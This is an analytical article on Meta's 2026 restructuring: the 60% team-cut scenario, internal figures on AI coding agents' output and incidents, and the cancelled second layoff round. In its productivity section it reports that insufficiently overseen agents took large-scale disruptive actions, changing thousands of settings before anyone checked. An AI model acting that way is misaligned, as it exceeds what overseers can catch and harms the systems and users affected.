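Meta said it had asked some teams to examine the possible effects of "redeployments, open role closures and cuts". It had not gone ahead with every scenario and said nobody had assumed it would. The exercise excluded several major units. Politis adds that, according to Meta, reassignment was always an alternative to layoffs. Meta also said it never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce.

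This is a reasonable description of how large companies plan. An executive who wants to know which work a team could drop might ask its leader how the team would manage with 30% fewer people, then with 60% fewer, and choose neither. Leaders tend to defend the size of their teams, and an extreme scenario forces them to say what they need. If a newspaper then reports only the 60% scenario, the company's plans look far more drastic than they were.

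Meta's account of the limits of the exercise is also more believable because the company confirmed the project, both rounds and the most damaging number. It could have refused to comment, as it did on the internal data about its AI agents.

Still, nobody outside Meta can check those limits, because the company would not name the units in the exercise. On the day of the May layoffs, a spokesperson had also declined to tell NPR which teams were growing or shrinking, according to Michigan Public's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026).

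The word "scenario" fits the 60% figure better than it fits the two rounds of layoffs. Meta carried out the first round in the month given in the planning documents. The Next Web reports that Meta said it cancelled the second, planned for November, before working out how many people would lose their jobs. Meta must have planned that round at least loosely to cancel it, so the round was a plan with a month but no final size.

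Some of what happened in May also looks like the start of the drastic scenario. By the end of that month, transfers and layoffs had shrunk some engineering units by as much as 30%, according to TechSpot. That is half of 60%, roughly what one would expect after the first of two equal rounds. The match could be a coincidence, since Meta also took many engineers from these units to produce training data.

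Meta's human-resources department had also created a tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", including hypothetical employees it called "10X" performers. Any company might want such a list to decide whose pay to raise, but managers would also need one before a deep cut.

### Why a 60% cut to a team is not 60% layoffs

Suppose a team has 20 positions, two of them vacant, and Meta wants to shrink it to eight. It closes the two vacancies, pushes out one poor performer, moves four people to other teams and lays off five. The team has 60% fewer positions, but Meta has laid off only five of the team's 18 employees, or 28%.

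The effect on the whole company also depends on the size of the affected teams. In November 2026, for example, Meta's French subsidiary was completing an agreement under which about 100 of its 300 employees would leave, according to La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026). Those departures would remove about a third of the subsidiary's staff but only about 0.15% of Meta's.

The company-wide layoff rate is roughly the share of staff in the affected teams, times the size of the cut, times the share of people leaving those teams who are laid off. In May, Meta laid off about 8,000 people and reassigned about 7,000, so layoffs made up 53% of the total. The table shows how much of the company would have to be in teams that shrank by the full 60%, both with this mix and if Meta reassigned nobody.

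| Layoffs across the company | Staff in affected teams if Meta reassigns nobody | Staff in affected teams with the mix of May |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 31% |
| 20% | 33% | 63% |
| 25% | 42% | 78% |
| 30% | 50% | 94% |
| 40% | 67% | Impossible |

These shares apply only if Meta lays off nobody in its other teams. They would be lower if Meta also made smaller cuts there, and higher if the 60% included closed vacancies, because fewer of the lost positions would then be layoffs.

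A company-wide layoff of 20% is therefore compatible with Meta's statement that the exercise covered only certain teams. The human-resources projection is harder to reconcile with that statement. If layoffs made up the same share of the reductions as in May, laying off 25% of staff would require more than three-quarters of Meta's employees to be in teams that shrank by the maximum, but Meta says it left out several major units. Either the November round would have relied much more on layoffs than the May round did, or the executive was also counting other departures.

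Gergely Orosz wrote in *The Pulse* that he suspected Meta had planned to lay off 30% to 40% of the company, or about 23,700 to 31,500 people. Orosz knows Meta's engineering teams well and was open about guessing, but he cited no document or source for the range. He also described the projection as a bigger layoff than the last one, although the document had allowed for one of the same size.

With May's mix, even the bottom of his range would require nearly every team to shrink by 60%, and the top would be impossible. Meta could have reached 30% by reassigning far fewer people in November, but no published evidence shows that it meant to.

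### The March claims, one by one

| What Reuters reported in March | Result |
|---|---|
| Layoffs could affect 20% or more of the company | Partly borne out |
| Meta had not settled the size | Borne out |
| Meta had set no date | Unresolved |
| Top executives had told other senior leaders to start planning cuts | Borne out |
| Meta wanted to offset the cost of AI infrastructure | Borne out |
| Meta was preparing for greater efficiency from AI-assisted workers | Borne out |

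The projection is good evidence that people inside Meta were discussing layoffs of more than 20%. In April, Reuters reported that further cuts would follow the 10% round, which is consistent with a larger total. But Meta laid off only about half of what the March report had described, and it says it never worked out the details of the rest.

The 20% could also have counted something other than layoffs. In May, Konduparty (2026) cited earlier Reuters reporting that layoffs and transfers together could affect nearly 20% of employees by the end of the year. A month later, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*, reported that the overhaul would ultimately affect about 20%. Perhaps the sources in March had heard a figure for everyone whose job would change, and either they or the reporters mistook it for layoffs. In that case, the March report overstated the planned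 layoffs by a factor of about two.

This is possible, but the projection makes it less likely, because the executive compared the planned cuts with earlier layoffs of 21,000 people. The combined figure was also "nearly 20%", while the March report had "20% or more". Only a document that separated layoffs from transfers could rule it out.

Reuters was right that the size of the cuts was still open in March. If Meta had not worked out the size of the November round by 19 May, when Zuckerberg called it off, it cannot have had a final total two months earlier.

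The planning documents scheduled the two rounds for May and November. Reuters's sources for the 13 March report said that Meta had set no date. They were right if executives chose those months later or still considered them provisional. Otherwise, they were wrong or out of date. By 17 April Reuters knew that the first round would come in late May, so executives had settled on that month within five weeks of the first report.

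**Instructions to leaders.** In its August statement, Meta acknowledged asking teams to plan for cuts, which comes close to this claim. Neither the statement nor Reuters said that anyone had given those teams a 20% target, but some retellings combined the instruction with that figure. *Meta Doubles Down* (Jordamøn, 2026) said that executives had instructed leaders "across the company" to plan for reductions that could eliminate 20% of employees. By Meta's account, only some teams took part, and the scenarios for individual teams went as high as 60%.

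Meta described Project OT as partly an effort to cut costs, and Zuckerberg had told employees in April that spending on computing left less money for staff. People familiar with the planning told Reuters that Meta also intended to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers, TechSpot reports. The March report had mentioned only infrastructure as a cost the layoffs would offset. The pay packages help explain why Meta's pay costs kept rising despite the layoffs.

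The planning documents support the second motive even more strongly than the March report did. That report referred to "AI-assisted workers", but one of the documents went further and described a company in which "workflows are automated", according to Arise News' *Meta's AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*. In March, SiliconANGLE had misquoted Reuters as referring to autonomous AI workers, which turned out to be closer to what Meta's executives had in mind.

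Zuckerberg's statement to employees that efficiency was not driving the layoffs does not necessarily contradict this, because he was talking about the May round. Executives could have cut 10% then mainly to save money while expecting AI to make deeper cuts possible in November.

### Whether Meta's denial was accurate

Stone's word "theoretical" fairly described the size of the cuts, which Meta had not settled. But the reporting was not "speculative", because executives had devised the project two months earlier and Meta later confirmed that it had asked teams to plan for cuts.

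Meta's leaders were no more open with their own staff. They did not address the layoff plans for more than a month after Reuters first reported them, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026), and employees criticised them for it. Meanwhile, senior managers received talking points with instructions to prepare their staff for jobs that would "evolve" because of AI. Executives may have kept quiet because they had not decided whom to lay off, and an early announcement would have alarmed people whose jobs were safe. But they knew the planning was real when they let employees read that the report was speculative.

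### What would settle the question

A document from before 13 March giving a company-wide total would show whether the 20% was a plan or a scenario, provided it counted layoffs separately from reassignments, closed vacancies and dismissals for poor performance. The figure was a plan if Zuckerberg had approved a total of 20% or more, or if executives had divided such a total among the units as targets. It was a scenario if someone in human resources had merely added up the most drastic answers from each team. Meta's statement that it never worked out the size of the second round implies that no approved total exists. The human-resources document is the closest thing to such a document that has come to light, and publishing it in full would at least show what the executive was counting.

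## Whether AI agents raised output at Meta

A team that loses 60% of its people can keep up its work only if those who stay produce, on average, two and a half times as much. Meta's figures from the first half of 2026 showed an increase in the features its users received, but it was far smaller than that. Reuters found the figures in internal posts and published them in its August investigation. Meta declined to comment on them, according to The Next Web.

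### The internal figures

| Measure at Meta | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time employees spent dealing with those incidents | +70% |

In a June post, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, reported that code changes had risen 220% from a year earlier and feature releases had risen 36%. Meta was therefore releasing more features overall, but about 57% fewer per code change.

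The 36% increase is large for a company of Meta's size, so The Next Web's conclusion that the agents were producing "volume rather than value" is too harsh. Meta's total headcount was slightly lower in June than a year before, so a bigger workforce does not explain the increase. The number of engineers may have grown, but probably not by a third. The increase is also close to the 30% rise in output per engineer that Li had reported in January.

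Features per change is a crude measure because Bosworth's first figure covers internal platforms and infrastructure. Engineers write much of that code to make systems cheaper or faster, not to add features for users.

The way a company measures output affects how many people it thinks it can lay off. If output per person rises by 36%, a company can do the same work with 26% fewer people, and if it rises by 220%, with 69% fewer. An executive who judged output by code changes could have thought a 60% cut was safe, while the feature count supported a cut less than half as large. Executives devised Project OT months before Bosworth's post, so his figures did not prompt it, but a company that tracked only code would have seen little reason to stop.

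Incidents rose by 40%, much less than code changes did. In the example, Meta would have had 56% fewer incidents per change, so the total rose only because there were far more changes. The average incident took about 21% more time to deal with, because the total time spent on incidents rose by 70%.

An April post said one reason for the trouble was that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". An engineer changing settings by hand will probably notice a mistake after the first few, but an agent with the same permissions can change thousands before anyone looks.

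The effect of the extra repair work depends on how much time engineers spent on repairs before. If they had been spending 5% of their hours on incidents, a 70% rise would bring that to 8.5% and leave them about 4% less time for everything else. If they had been spending 15%, they would have about 12% less. The 36% rise in features already reflects this lost time, but not the harm that outages do to users and advertisers.

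In June, attackers misused Meta's AI customer-support tool to get into well-known Instagram accounts. Orosz counted this among a series of embarrassing outages that followed the layoffs and reassignments. The security failure was serious, but it is weak evidence about coding agents because the flaw was in a product Meta offered to customers, not in the tools its engineers used to write code.

### Why code grew faster than features

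Meta's targets for AI-written code gave engineers a reason to produce more of it, so some of the 220% may be code that nobody needed.

Meta's new way of working also produced code that the company never intended to release. TechSpot reports that in 2025 the product executive Ime Archibong started a pilot with five pods, each with two or three engineers and a designer. They built prototypes in four-week sprints instead of following six-month plans. Archibong compared this to fast play in basketball, which lets a team "take more shots". If a pod builds four prototypes and releases the best one, the code for the other three never reaches users. That can still be a better use of six months than building a single product that nobody wants.

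Other code reaches users later. In early September, Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse, which shares its name with the models behind it. Zuckerberg said on the October results call that Muse had gone from an idea on a whiteboard to a finished product in about eight months, according to the translation in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), so work on it began around January. When Bosworth wrote his post in June, Meta had been developing one of its most important products of the year for about five months, but that work had not yet added any features to the count.

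The engineers Meta moved to producing training data are a similar case. Meta said their data helped train a model it released in July. When output is measured by counting features, their work looks like lost output until the model improves a product, and even then it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from their data.

A feature count may also miss improvements to existing systems. On the July results call, Li said that changes to Meta's advertising models had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%. Users would not notice anything new, but Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising. Li also said that AI agents were helping engineers test changes to how Meta ranks posts, and that more of these agents' changes had gone live in the first half of the year. She did not say how much of the advertising gain came from agents, so their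 effect on Meta's main source of revenue could be large or negligible.

### The layoffs, the reassignments and the lack of a comparison

Meta was losing engineers during those months, through the May layoffs and reassignments to training-data work. With fewer people building features, the agents would look less useful than they were. If a team loses a quarter of its engineers and still releases as many features as before, each remaining engineer is releasing a third more. Fear of layoffs could have made the agents look more useful than they were, since people worried about their jobs may work longer hours or rush out small features to have something to show.

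Meta's main layoffs, on 20 May, cannot explain the first problems. In March, infrastructure teams had already reported "reliability warning signs" connected with AI-written code, and the post about disruptive agents also came before the layoffs. A post written in June could cover at most six weeks of the layoffs' effects. Losing the people who knew the systems best may have made later incidents slower to fix, but Reuters did not give a monthly breakdown that would separate the effect of the layoffs from that of other causes.

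Meta also had no group of similar teams working without agents. If the number of features would have risen by 15% anyway, perhaps because Meta had hired better engineers or removed some layers of approval, the agents raised it by only about 18% (1.36 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.18). If the number would otherwise have fallen by 10%, the agents raised it by about 51%. Meta could have narrowed this range by giving agents to some teams at random and withholding them from others for a few months. Comparing teams that chose to use agents heavily with teams that did not is less reliable, because the heavy users may already have been faster.

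### Zuckerberg's July admission and forecast

Zuckerberg told employees at a town hall on 2 July that agents' progress over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to Aaj News' *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026), which carried a Reuters report based on a recording. He added that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet" and that executives had misjudged the timing of the changes.

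He also said that in January and February they had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, and that Meta's top people had worried the company would adapt too slowly.

Zuckerberg was saying that agents had improved more slowly than he had hoped, a much weaker claim than saying they were useless. The admission is credible because it reflected badly on his decisions. But many of his listeners feared that agents would replace them, so he had a reason to play down what agents could do.

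Four weeks later he told investors that AI was "helping our teams build new experiences and ship faster". The two statements are compatible, because a company that releases 36% more features is working faster but is still far from able to shrink its teams by 60%.

At the town hall, Zuckerberg also predicted that Meta would see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, or between early October 2026 and early January 2027. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected* notes that he did not name the products or teams that would deliver them. One successful AI product could fulfil the forecast even if Meta's engineers got no faster.

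Meta reported its third-quarter results on 21 October, less than three weeks into that period. Its staff had shrunk by more than a tenth since the spring. In the announcement, Zuckerberg said "our investments are paying off" and "we're seeing velocity across the board". On the call, he said the company's pace had picked up recently. Besides Muse, he mentioned Forum and Seller, which small teams had built, and Muse Charm, a device that had gone from concept to mass production in under a year. Gerut reports that Meta had released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, a week earlier.

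More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Zuckerberg expects it to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). In October it was still expensive to run, and he was counting on it to use computing power ten times more efficiently within a year.

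In early December, with about four weeks of the forecast period left, the forecast was already looking good for products but was harder to judge for engineering. Meta did most of the work on Muse before July, during the months when Zuckerberg thought agents were falling short, so its launch is poor evidence that they improved afterwards. A large company can also build one product quickly by assigning its best people to it. Li again listed the cost of other companies' AI models among the main reasons for higher expenses, but that cost reflects how much AI Meta used, not what it got in return. The best test would be to repeat Bosworth's feature count for the second half of the year.

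### Controlled studies of AI and software work

Some researchers have created a comparison group by choosing at random who may use AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a third large company. A randomly chosen group of the 4,867 developers got a tool that suggested code as they typed. They completed about 26% more tasks than the others, with a margin of error from roughly 6% to 46%. The study measured tasks by pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review, so its result is open to the same doubt as Meta's count of code changes. The tool was also much simpler than an agent.

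METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured time instead. Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

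The tools in that trial are long out of date, but the gap between what people felt and what the researchers measured is still relevant to Meta. Executives who were "super optimistic" after trying a coding agent could have been making the same mistake, and so could Meta's employees. The Next Web reports that in August Bosworth told employees to stop asking for time off based on gains from AI. Some of them had presumably saved time, but feeling that they worked faster does not prove it.

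METR ran the experiment again in late 2025 with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, so the trial left out cases where AI was likely to help most.

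Taking 18% less time means finishing 22% more tasks in the same hours. That is somewhat below the 36% rise in features at Meta. Meta's figures cover later agents, but they also reflect everything else that changed at the company. None of these studies found a gain close to the 150% needed to maintain output after a 60% cut.

### Why Meta's output could lag behind better models

The models had improved a lot by November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) found that they usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours the tasks take skilled people. This was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and doubling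 about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best agents in November could handle tasks nearly three times as long as the best agents could in June, when Bosworth wrote his post.

A company does not speed up at the same rate, partly because much of its work is harder to check than a test problem. On the July call, Zuckerberg called coding "an inherently digital and closed loop activity". An agent can quickly test whether its code works, but Meta may need weeks of data on user behavior to learn whether people want a new feature.

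Human review also limits how much agents can raise output. Suppose a team's engineers can properly review 100 code changes a week, and agents raise the number written from 100 to 320. Either 220 changes wait, which delays features, or each change gets less than a third of the attention it used to, which lets more faults through. Orosz described experiments in which the software company Linear and Anthropic let agents fix bugs automatically. The experiments worked better than people might have expected not long before, but engineers still had to review the code before using it.

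Reorganising also slows work at first, because engineers who join a pod have to learn parts of the job that specialists used to do, and those who take over a departed colleague's system have to learn how it works. Meta reorganised much of the company within a few months, so the figures for the first half of 2026 reflect much of this disruption but few of the new structure's benefits.

Small improvements in reliability can also take time to raise output. Suppose a feature takes five steps, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete all five without a mistake only 59% of the time, so an engineer has to check everything. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it will succeed on 90% of features, and the engineer can start to check only the riskiest ones. This improvement might do little for a team's output until its engineers trust the agent enough to check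 less of its work.

Project OT depended on agents reaching that point during 2026. Bosworth's figures are good evidence that agents had not reached it at Meta by the spring. The agents available in November were much more capable and could take over some of the testing and review that had delayed features, so the figures are a poor guide to what the same engineers could do with those later agents.

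## Why Meta called off the second round of cuts

On the night of 19 May 2026, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg met senior executives and stopped planning for the November round. Reuters learned of the reversal from an internal document but could not determine why he did it or what Meta now plans, according to Politis.

Zuckerberg seems to have decided quickly. On 18 May Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, told employees that many parts of Meta could now work with "a flatter structure" and smaller teams. In its story about her memo, carried by The Star, Reuters still expected deep cuts later in the year. Either Zuckerberg changed his mind within about a day, or very few people knew he was reconsidering.

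Several outlets gave reasons for the reversal. Engadget wrote under its headline that the AI "wasn't good enough", while People Matters' *Meta considered cutting teams by 60%, employee backlash helped slow restructuring* gave employees some of the credit. The Next Web wrote that Meta gave up the plan when the technology did not deliver, but reported further down that Reuters could not establish what had changed Zuckerberg's mind. Reuters wrote that he "blinked", which suggests he gave way to pressure but does not specify what kind.

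Reuters described three problems that Meta had by the night of 19 May: employees were in revolt, internal data suggested that AI agents were disappointing, and some investors doubted that the AI spending would pay off. Some of the most striking evidence dates from later, so it cannot have influenced Zuckerberg's decision.

| Possible reason | Evidence from before the reversal | Evidence from after it |
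|---|---|---|
| Staff resistance | Angry internal posts, a petition, flyers, a union drive in Britain | Bosworth's remarks on morale in June |
| Disappointing agents | Warnings from infrastructure teams in March, a post about disruptive agents in April | Bosworth's feature count in June, Zuckerberg's admission in July |
| Investor doubts | A poor reaction to the higher spending forecast of 29 April | Negative free cash flow, reported in October |

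### The staff revolt

For a month, Meta's leaders said nothing about the March report, and many employees replied to executives' posts on Workplace, the company's internal network, with pictures of elephants, meaning the elephant in the room. Gale's confirmation in April did not end the uncertainty. Reuters had by then reported that more cuts would follow in the second half of the year, so employees who kept their jobs in May could still lose them a few months later.

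The tracking software that Meta introduced in April made this worse, because it recorded US employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. A model trained on such recordings learns to predict a person's next click or keystroke, which an agent can then make without the person. Meta said its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Zuckerberg told employees that AI models learn "by watching really smart people do things", The Straits Times reports, citing Wired.

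Many employees concluded, with good reason, that Meta was making them train their own replacements. Gale's memo named two of the units to which Meta was moving people, Applied AI Engineering and the Agent Transformation Accelerator. The Star reports that both aimed to build agents that could do tasks then performed by staff. Employees referred to being transferred as being "drafted". Meta said the recordings were meant to help it build agents for its customers, but they could have served both purposes.

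By 12 May employees had taken their protest offline, leaving flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers at several US offices. The flyers asked colleagues whether they wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory". *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices* (Paul, 2026) called the protest the most visible sign yet of an emerging labour movement at Meta. The flyers and an online petition cited the US law that protects workers who organise for better conditions. In Britain, a group of employees had started a recruitment drive with United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union.

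More than 1,000 people, about 1.3% of Meta's staff, had signed the petition by 18 May. Many others who agreed with it probably kept quiet, because signing meant criticising an employer that was about to choose 8,000 people to lay off. The petition opposed the software, not the layoffs. No report from before the reversal mentions a strike or a threat of one, and the British union drive was still looking for members.

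Resignations were a greater risk for Meta. In *The Pulse*, Orosz argued that large layoffs push the best employees to leave, because they no longer feel safe and have the most offers from elsewhere. Expecting a second round in November would have made this worse by giving employees six months to look for another job, and those Meta most wanted to keep would have found one fastest. Calling off the round immediately gave them less reason to leave.

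### When Meta surveyed its staff

Favourable answers in Meta's internal Pulse survey fell from 74% to 55%, which is the most quoted measure of the revolt. TechSpot and The Next Web both call it the half-year survey, but neither gives its date, and Politis says only that morale fell over the period. The result could have influenced Zuckerberg if employees answered before 19 May, but if they answered in June, it partly measures their reaction to the layoffs.

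Meta's past practice suggests the earlier date for the survey. In 2023 the company surveyed staff from 26 April to 10 May and compared the answers with those from October 2022, according to a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. If Meta kept the same schedule in 2026, the survey closed nine days before the reversal, after the company had confirmed the layoffs and introduced the tracking software. Zuckerberg might then have seen at least early results before deciding. The survey probably did come before the decision, but Meta may have changed its schedule since 2023, so it is not safe to treat the survey as a cause.

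The 2023 survey also gives reason to doubt that low morale alone would have stopped him. Only 26% of respondents had confidence in Meta's leadership, and 43% felt valued, down 15 percentage points. Meta still went ahead with the last of that year's layoffs at the end of May, according to an article on Tufts University's Digital Planet site. But Zuckerberg had announced the 2023 cuts in March, whereas in 2026 he had announced nothing about November and could drop the round without publicly reversing himself.

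### Disappointing agents and doubtful investors

Meta's staff received some of the bad news about agents early enough that it could have influenced the decision, with warnings about reliability and disruptive agents coming in March and April. Bosworth's comparison of code changes with new features came in June, although executives may have seen earlier versions of his figures.

Zuckerberg's own account also fits this explanation. He admitted on 2 July that agents had fallen short for at least four months, which would mean the disappointment had begun by early March. However, he said this six weeks after the reversal, and people often remember their doubts as starting earlier than they did.

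Slow progress gave Zuckerberg a reason to cut fewer people in November, or to wait, but it does not explain why he stopped planning the round six months before it was due. In July he still expected significant benefits from AI by early January at the latest. If he had been equally hopeful in May, he could have kept the November round as an option and decided in the autumn, when he would have known much more about the agents.

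The first round better explains the timing. On 20 May Zuckerberg had to write to the remaining employees, who had read that more cuts were coming. He could confirm the second round, avoid the subject or rule it out. Confirming it would have prolonged the revolt, and after a month of elephant pictures, avoiding the subject would have looked like confirmation. This is an inference from the dates, but it explains why he decided that night. Both causes may have played a part. Zuckerberg might have accepted months more of anger if agents had been doing the work of thousands of people, but they were falling short, so he had less reason to.

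Investor doubts about Meta's spending explain the decision less well. Investors reacted badly in April when Meta raised its spending forecast, but shareholders who think a company spends too much usually want it to cut costs, so their doubts gave Meta more reason to keep the second round. Shareholders also had little power to force a change. The news agency AFP describes Zuckerberg as having near-absolute power over Meta.

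The reversal did have one financial advantage, in that it probably spared Meta a charge against its 2026 profit. If Meta had laid off a quarter of its staff over the two rounds, as one human-resources executive projected, the November round would have covered about 11,700 people and saved about $4.4 billion a year, at the earlier estimate of $380,000 each. But people laid off in May stayed on the payroll for at least two months, and on the same terms a November round would have saved nothing before January. Severance at the May rate would have cost about $1.7 billion, and much or all of it would probably have counted against profit in 2026. Meta had promised higher operating profit for that year. No published document shows that this influenced Zuckerberg, and it would have been a reason to delay the cuts by a few months rather than drop them.

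### Promises and concessions

According to Hoodline (2026), Zuckerberg wrote to employees on 20 May, "We do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". He added that Meta needed to give its people more stability.

This did not repair morale quickly. On 2 June Bosworth told employees that the mood was perhaps not the worst in his 20 years at the company but was "probably up there". IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'* reports that he compared it with the aftermath of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Kanchwala's *'Most People Find The Work Soul-Crushing'* reports that someone interrupted a livestreamed staff meeting with an expletive-filled outburst.

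In a memo that month, Zuckerberg admitted that Meta had made mistakes in reshaping its workforce and would "almost certainly make more". He said Meta had reassigned so many people because the new roles let it shrink teams knowing that, where it had cut too deeply, "we could transfer some people back". Gupta (2026) quotes the memo in *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026*. The 7,000 reassigned employees were therefore partly a reserve. Meta could return an engineer to an overloaded team in days, but after a layoff it would have to recruit a replacement and teach them the system. By August some engineers had gone back to their old teams.

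Meta made other concessions too. Bosworth promised more openness from leaders and said that reassigned employees could apply for other jobs in the company. IBTimes UK's *Meta Floats Bigger Snack Budget After AI Shakeup Tanks Employee Morale* adds that budgets for travel, events and office snacks would go up. According to CXM's *Meta’s Employee Morale Crisis*, Meta also limited how many people one manager could oversee. That limit matters more than the larger budgets, because Project OT had depended on unit heads who each managed 30 to 50 people. The change suggests that Meta was retreating from part of the new structure as well as from the layoffs.

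The end of the tracking is a poor measure of how far Meta gave in to employees. While the programme was running, the company let them pause the recording, but only for 30 minutes at a time. It suspended the software only after the data exposure in June. By then the petition had been circulating for at least six weeks and had well over 1,000 signatures. A Meta spokesperson said the company was pausing the programme while it investigated and had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any data. The data exposure was therefore the immediate cause, although the protest may have made the decision easier.

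Meta also changed its public message. During the summer it ran an advertisement about "betting on people", and in August Zuckerberg published his essay predicting an abundance of jobs. Both presented Meta as a company that uses AI to help people rather than replace them. Neither is strong evidence of its staffing plans, since Meta could say the same things before another round of layoffs.

### What "company-wide" and "this year" leave open

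Zuckerberg wrote that he did not "expect" more layoffs, and in June he told employees that he did not want to "over promise" because the world was changing in ways Meta could not control. His forecast had held by early December, but it is narrower than it may seem.

Because the promise covers only "company-wide" layoffs, Meta could still cut single divisions, offices or teams. The spring round of about 700 layoffs would not have broken the promise. If Meta cut three divisions of 10,000 people by 20% each, in different months, 6,000 people would lose their jobs without any company-wide layoff. The promise also doesn't address people whom Meta dismisses for poor performance, as it did with thousands in early 2025.

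The clearest later case is Meta's November plan to cut a third of the jobs at its French subsidiary. *Meta licencie un tiers de ses emplois en France* (Erculisse, 2026) uses the French word for laying people off in its headline, but the article describes a plan for voluntary departures with generous payouts. The plan is compatible with Zuckerberg's promise because it covers one country and relies on volunteers. It is also tiny for a company of Meta's size, so it is weak evidence about whether larger cuts are coming.

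"This year" ends on 31 December 2026, and Meta had not ruled out layoffs in 2027, though no plan for them had become public by early December. People Matters described the wider transformation as on hold rather than abandoned, because small AI-assisted teams were still working in parts of the company.

Zuckerberg will have some stronger reasons to cut in 2027 than he had in May. Depreciation on the equipment bought in 2026 will reduce profit more, and the agents are much better. But Meta already has fewer people than it had at the end of 2023, and another round would lose it much of the trust it has tried to win back. If he and his executives hold their annual retreat in January again, as they did when they devised Project OT, they will meet within weeks of the promise expiring.
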